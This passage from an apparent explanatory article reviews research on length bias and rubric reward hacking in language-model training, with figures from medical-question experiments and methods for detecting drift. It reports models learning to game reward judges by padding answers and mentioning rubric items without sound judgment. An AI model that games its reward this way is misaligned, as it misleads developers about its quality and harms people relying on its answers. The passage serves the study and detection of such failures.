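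Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, avoid this by using only quality to decide which answers to encourage, then adding a bonus for the shorter answers in that group. In the example, the answer that scored 5 would get no bonus.

In tests on two models, this method cut output by about 32 percent compared with training on quality alone. It kept 98 and 102 percent of the average quality gain, while two methods that adjust the reward itself kept 68 to 76 percent. Scores fell by about one point on a test of following instructions and by slightly less on hard prompts, but gains in creative writing roughly offset these losses. Output includes the model's reasoning, so the visible answers may not have become a third shorter.

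Another remedy is to balance the training pairs. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. This removed the correlation between length and reward on two datasets but hardly changed it on RLCD. The reward model also lost whatever else it could have learned from the discarded pairs. Its accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent on WebGPT, close to guessing, and by 7 to 8 points on the others. When a language model was trained on the reward model's scores, its answers on Stack shrank from 257 tokens to 148 and won 57 percent of comparisons with answers from ordinary training, but on RLCD they won only 44 percent.

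Writing new pairs avoids discarding data. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity. The risk, as in the exercise example, is that if the longer version contains useful detail, the reward model learns to penalise that detail.

A third approach, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, whose sum predicts people's choices. An extra training term pushes the length output's correlation with the token count towards 1 and the quality output's towards 0. Developers then discard the length output and train the language model on the quality output alone. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and gave better results at a given length than a penalty did.

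But it assumes that quality and length should be unrelated. If thorough treatment plans really are better than brief ones, part of their advantage ends up in the output that developers discard. The length-controlled win rate has the same problem. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) attribute length bias to the mistaken assumption that people always prefer longer responses. Assuming that length never matters would also be a mistake, and they propose an adaptive correction.

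### How models learn to satisfy rubrics

A rubric lists what an answer should contain. When it is used for training, a model judge checks each item, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical questions. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they couldn't.

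On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90 percent of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent was for correctness or for leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

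*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how the reward changed when researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases before any training. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore gain more reward by mentioning extra facts than by drawing the right conclusion from them.

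After training, the 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

Making the answers 42 percent shorter raised the score on the doctors' criteria only to 27.1. Length deductions like the one in HealthBench Professional should discourage padding, but this result suggests they won't restore missing judgment.

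Grouping the criteria helped more. Suppose a rubric for the bus question gives one point each for the price, the saving, the grant, the six-year payback and the advice to order by 30 June. An answer that gives only the price, the saving and the grant scores 3/5. If the last three items count only when all three are present, the same answer scores 2/5, because it mentions the grant without using it.

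Grouping the medical criteria this way, without changing their wording, raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. A fuller version, which also lists failures that cancel a group's points, such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8 and had a higher rubric score than ordinary training. That is still well below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because the groups' scores are added together and extra material can still earn points. The fuller version also did slightly worse on a test of research questions, where broad coverage was the aim.

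In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) report a similar trade-off within rubrics in chat, science and medicine, where some sub-scores fall as the total rises. A developer who rewards a model for "depth" should therefore check the separate scores to see whether a higher total comes from more inferences or only from more topics.

### Keeping one test out of training

Researchers found all these failures by using a measure that the model hadn't trained on. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge's scores kept rising until the end of training, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark not used in training, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

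Developers who train on these scores should keep at least one test out of training, preferably one of a different kind. If the reward is a rubric, the test could be a set of reader questions or a set of sources with altered figures. A model that has learned to mention a grant may still give the wrong advice when the figure is changed to $0. Developers also shouldn't use this test to choose between many versions of a model, because that would select for versions that score well because of the test's weaknesses.

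The test needs to be run on answers from the newly trained model, because training changes what the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction worked or replaced the bias with another. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without side effects.

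*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a practical check in which, every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers to unfamiliar prompts. A growing gap between their scores is a warning that the model is learning to score well with the training judge rather than to write better answers.

A second model judge can't replace experts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges compared a rubric-trained model with the untrained one on science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 1 percent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it 90 percent of the time.

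A judge's agreement with experts can also change during training. On the untrained model's answers to medical prompts, the judge GPT-4o-mini agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of stronger models on 83 percent of criteria. As training went on, the share of its newly awarded points that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. These figures measure different things, but they show that a judge's agreement with the panel on old answers is a poor guide to its reliability on points a model has just learned to earn.

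After each major round of training, experts should compare a fresh sample of answers from the old and new models without knowing which model wrote which. Developers can then check whether the answers the experts preferred also score higher on the test, both overall and in pairs where the experts preferred the shorter answer. If they no longer do, developers should revise or replace the test before relying on it again.
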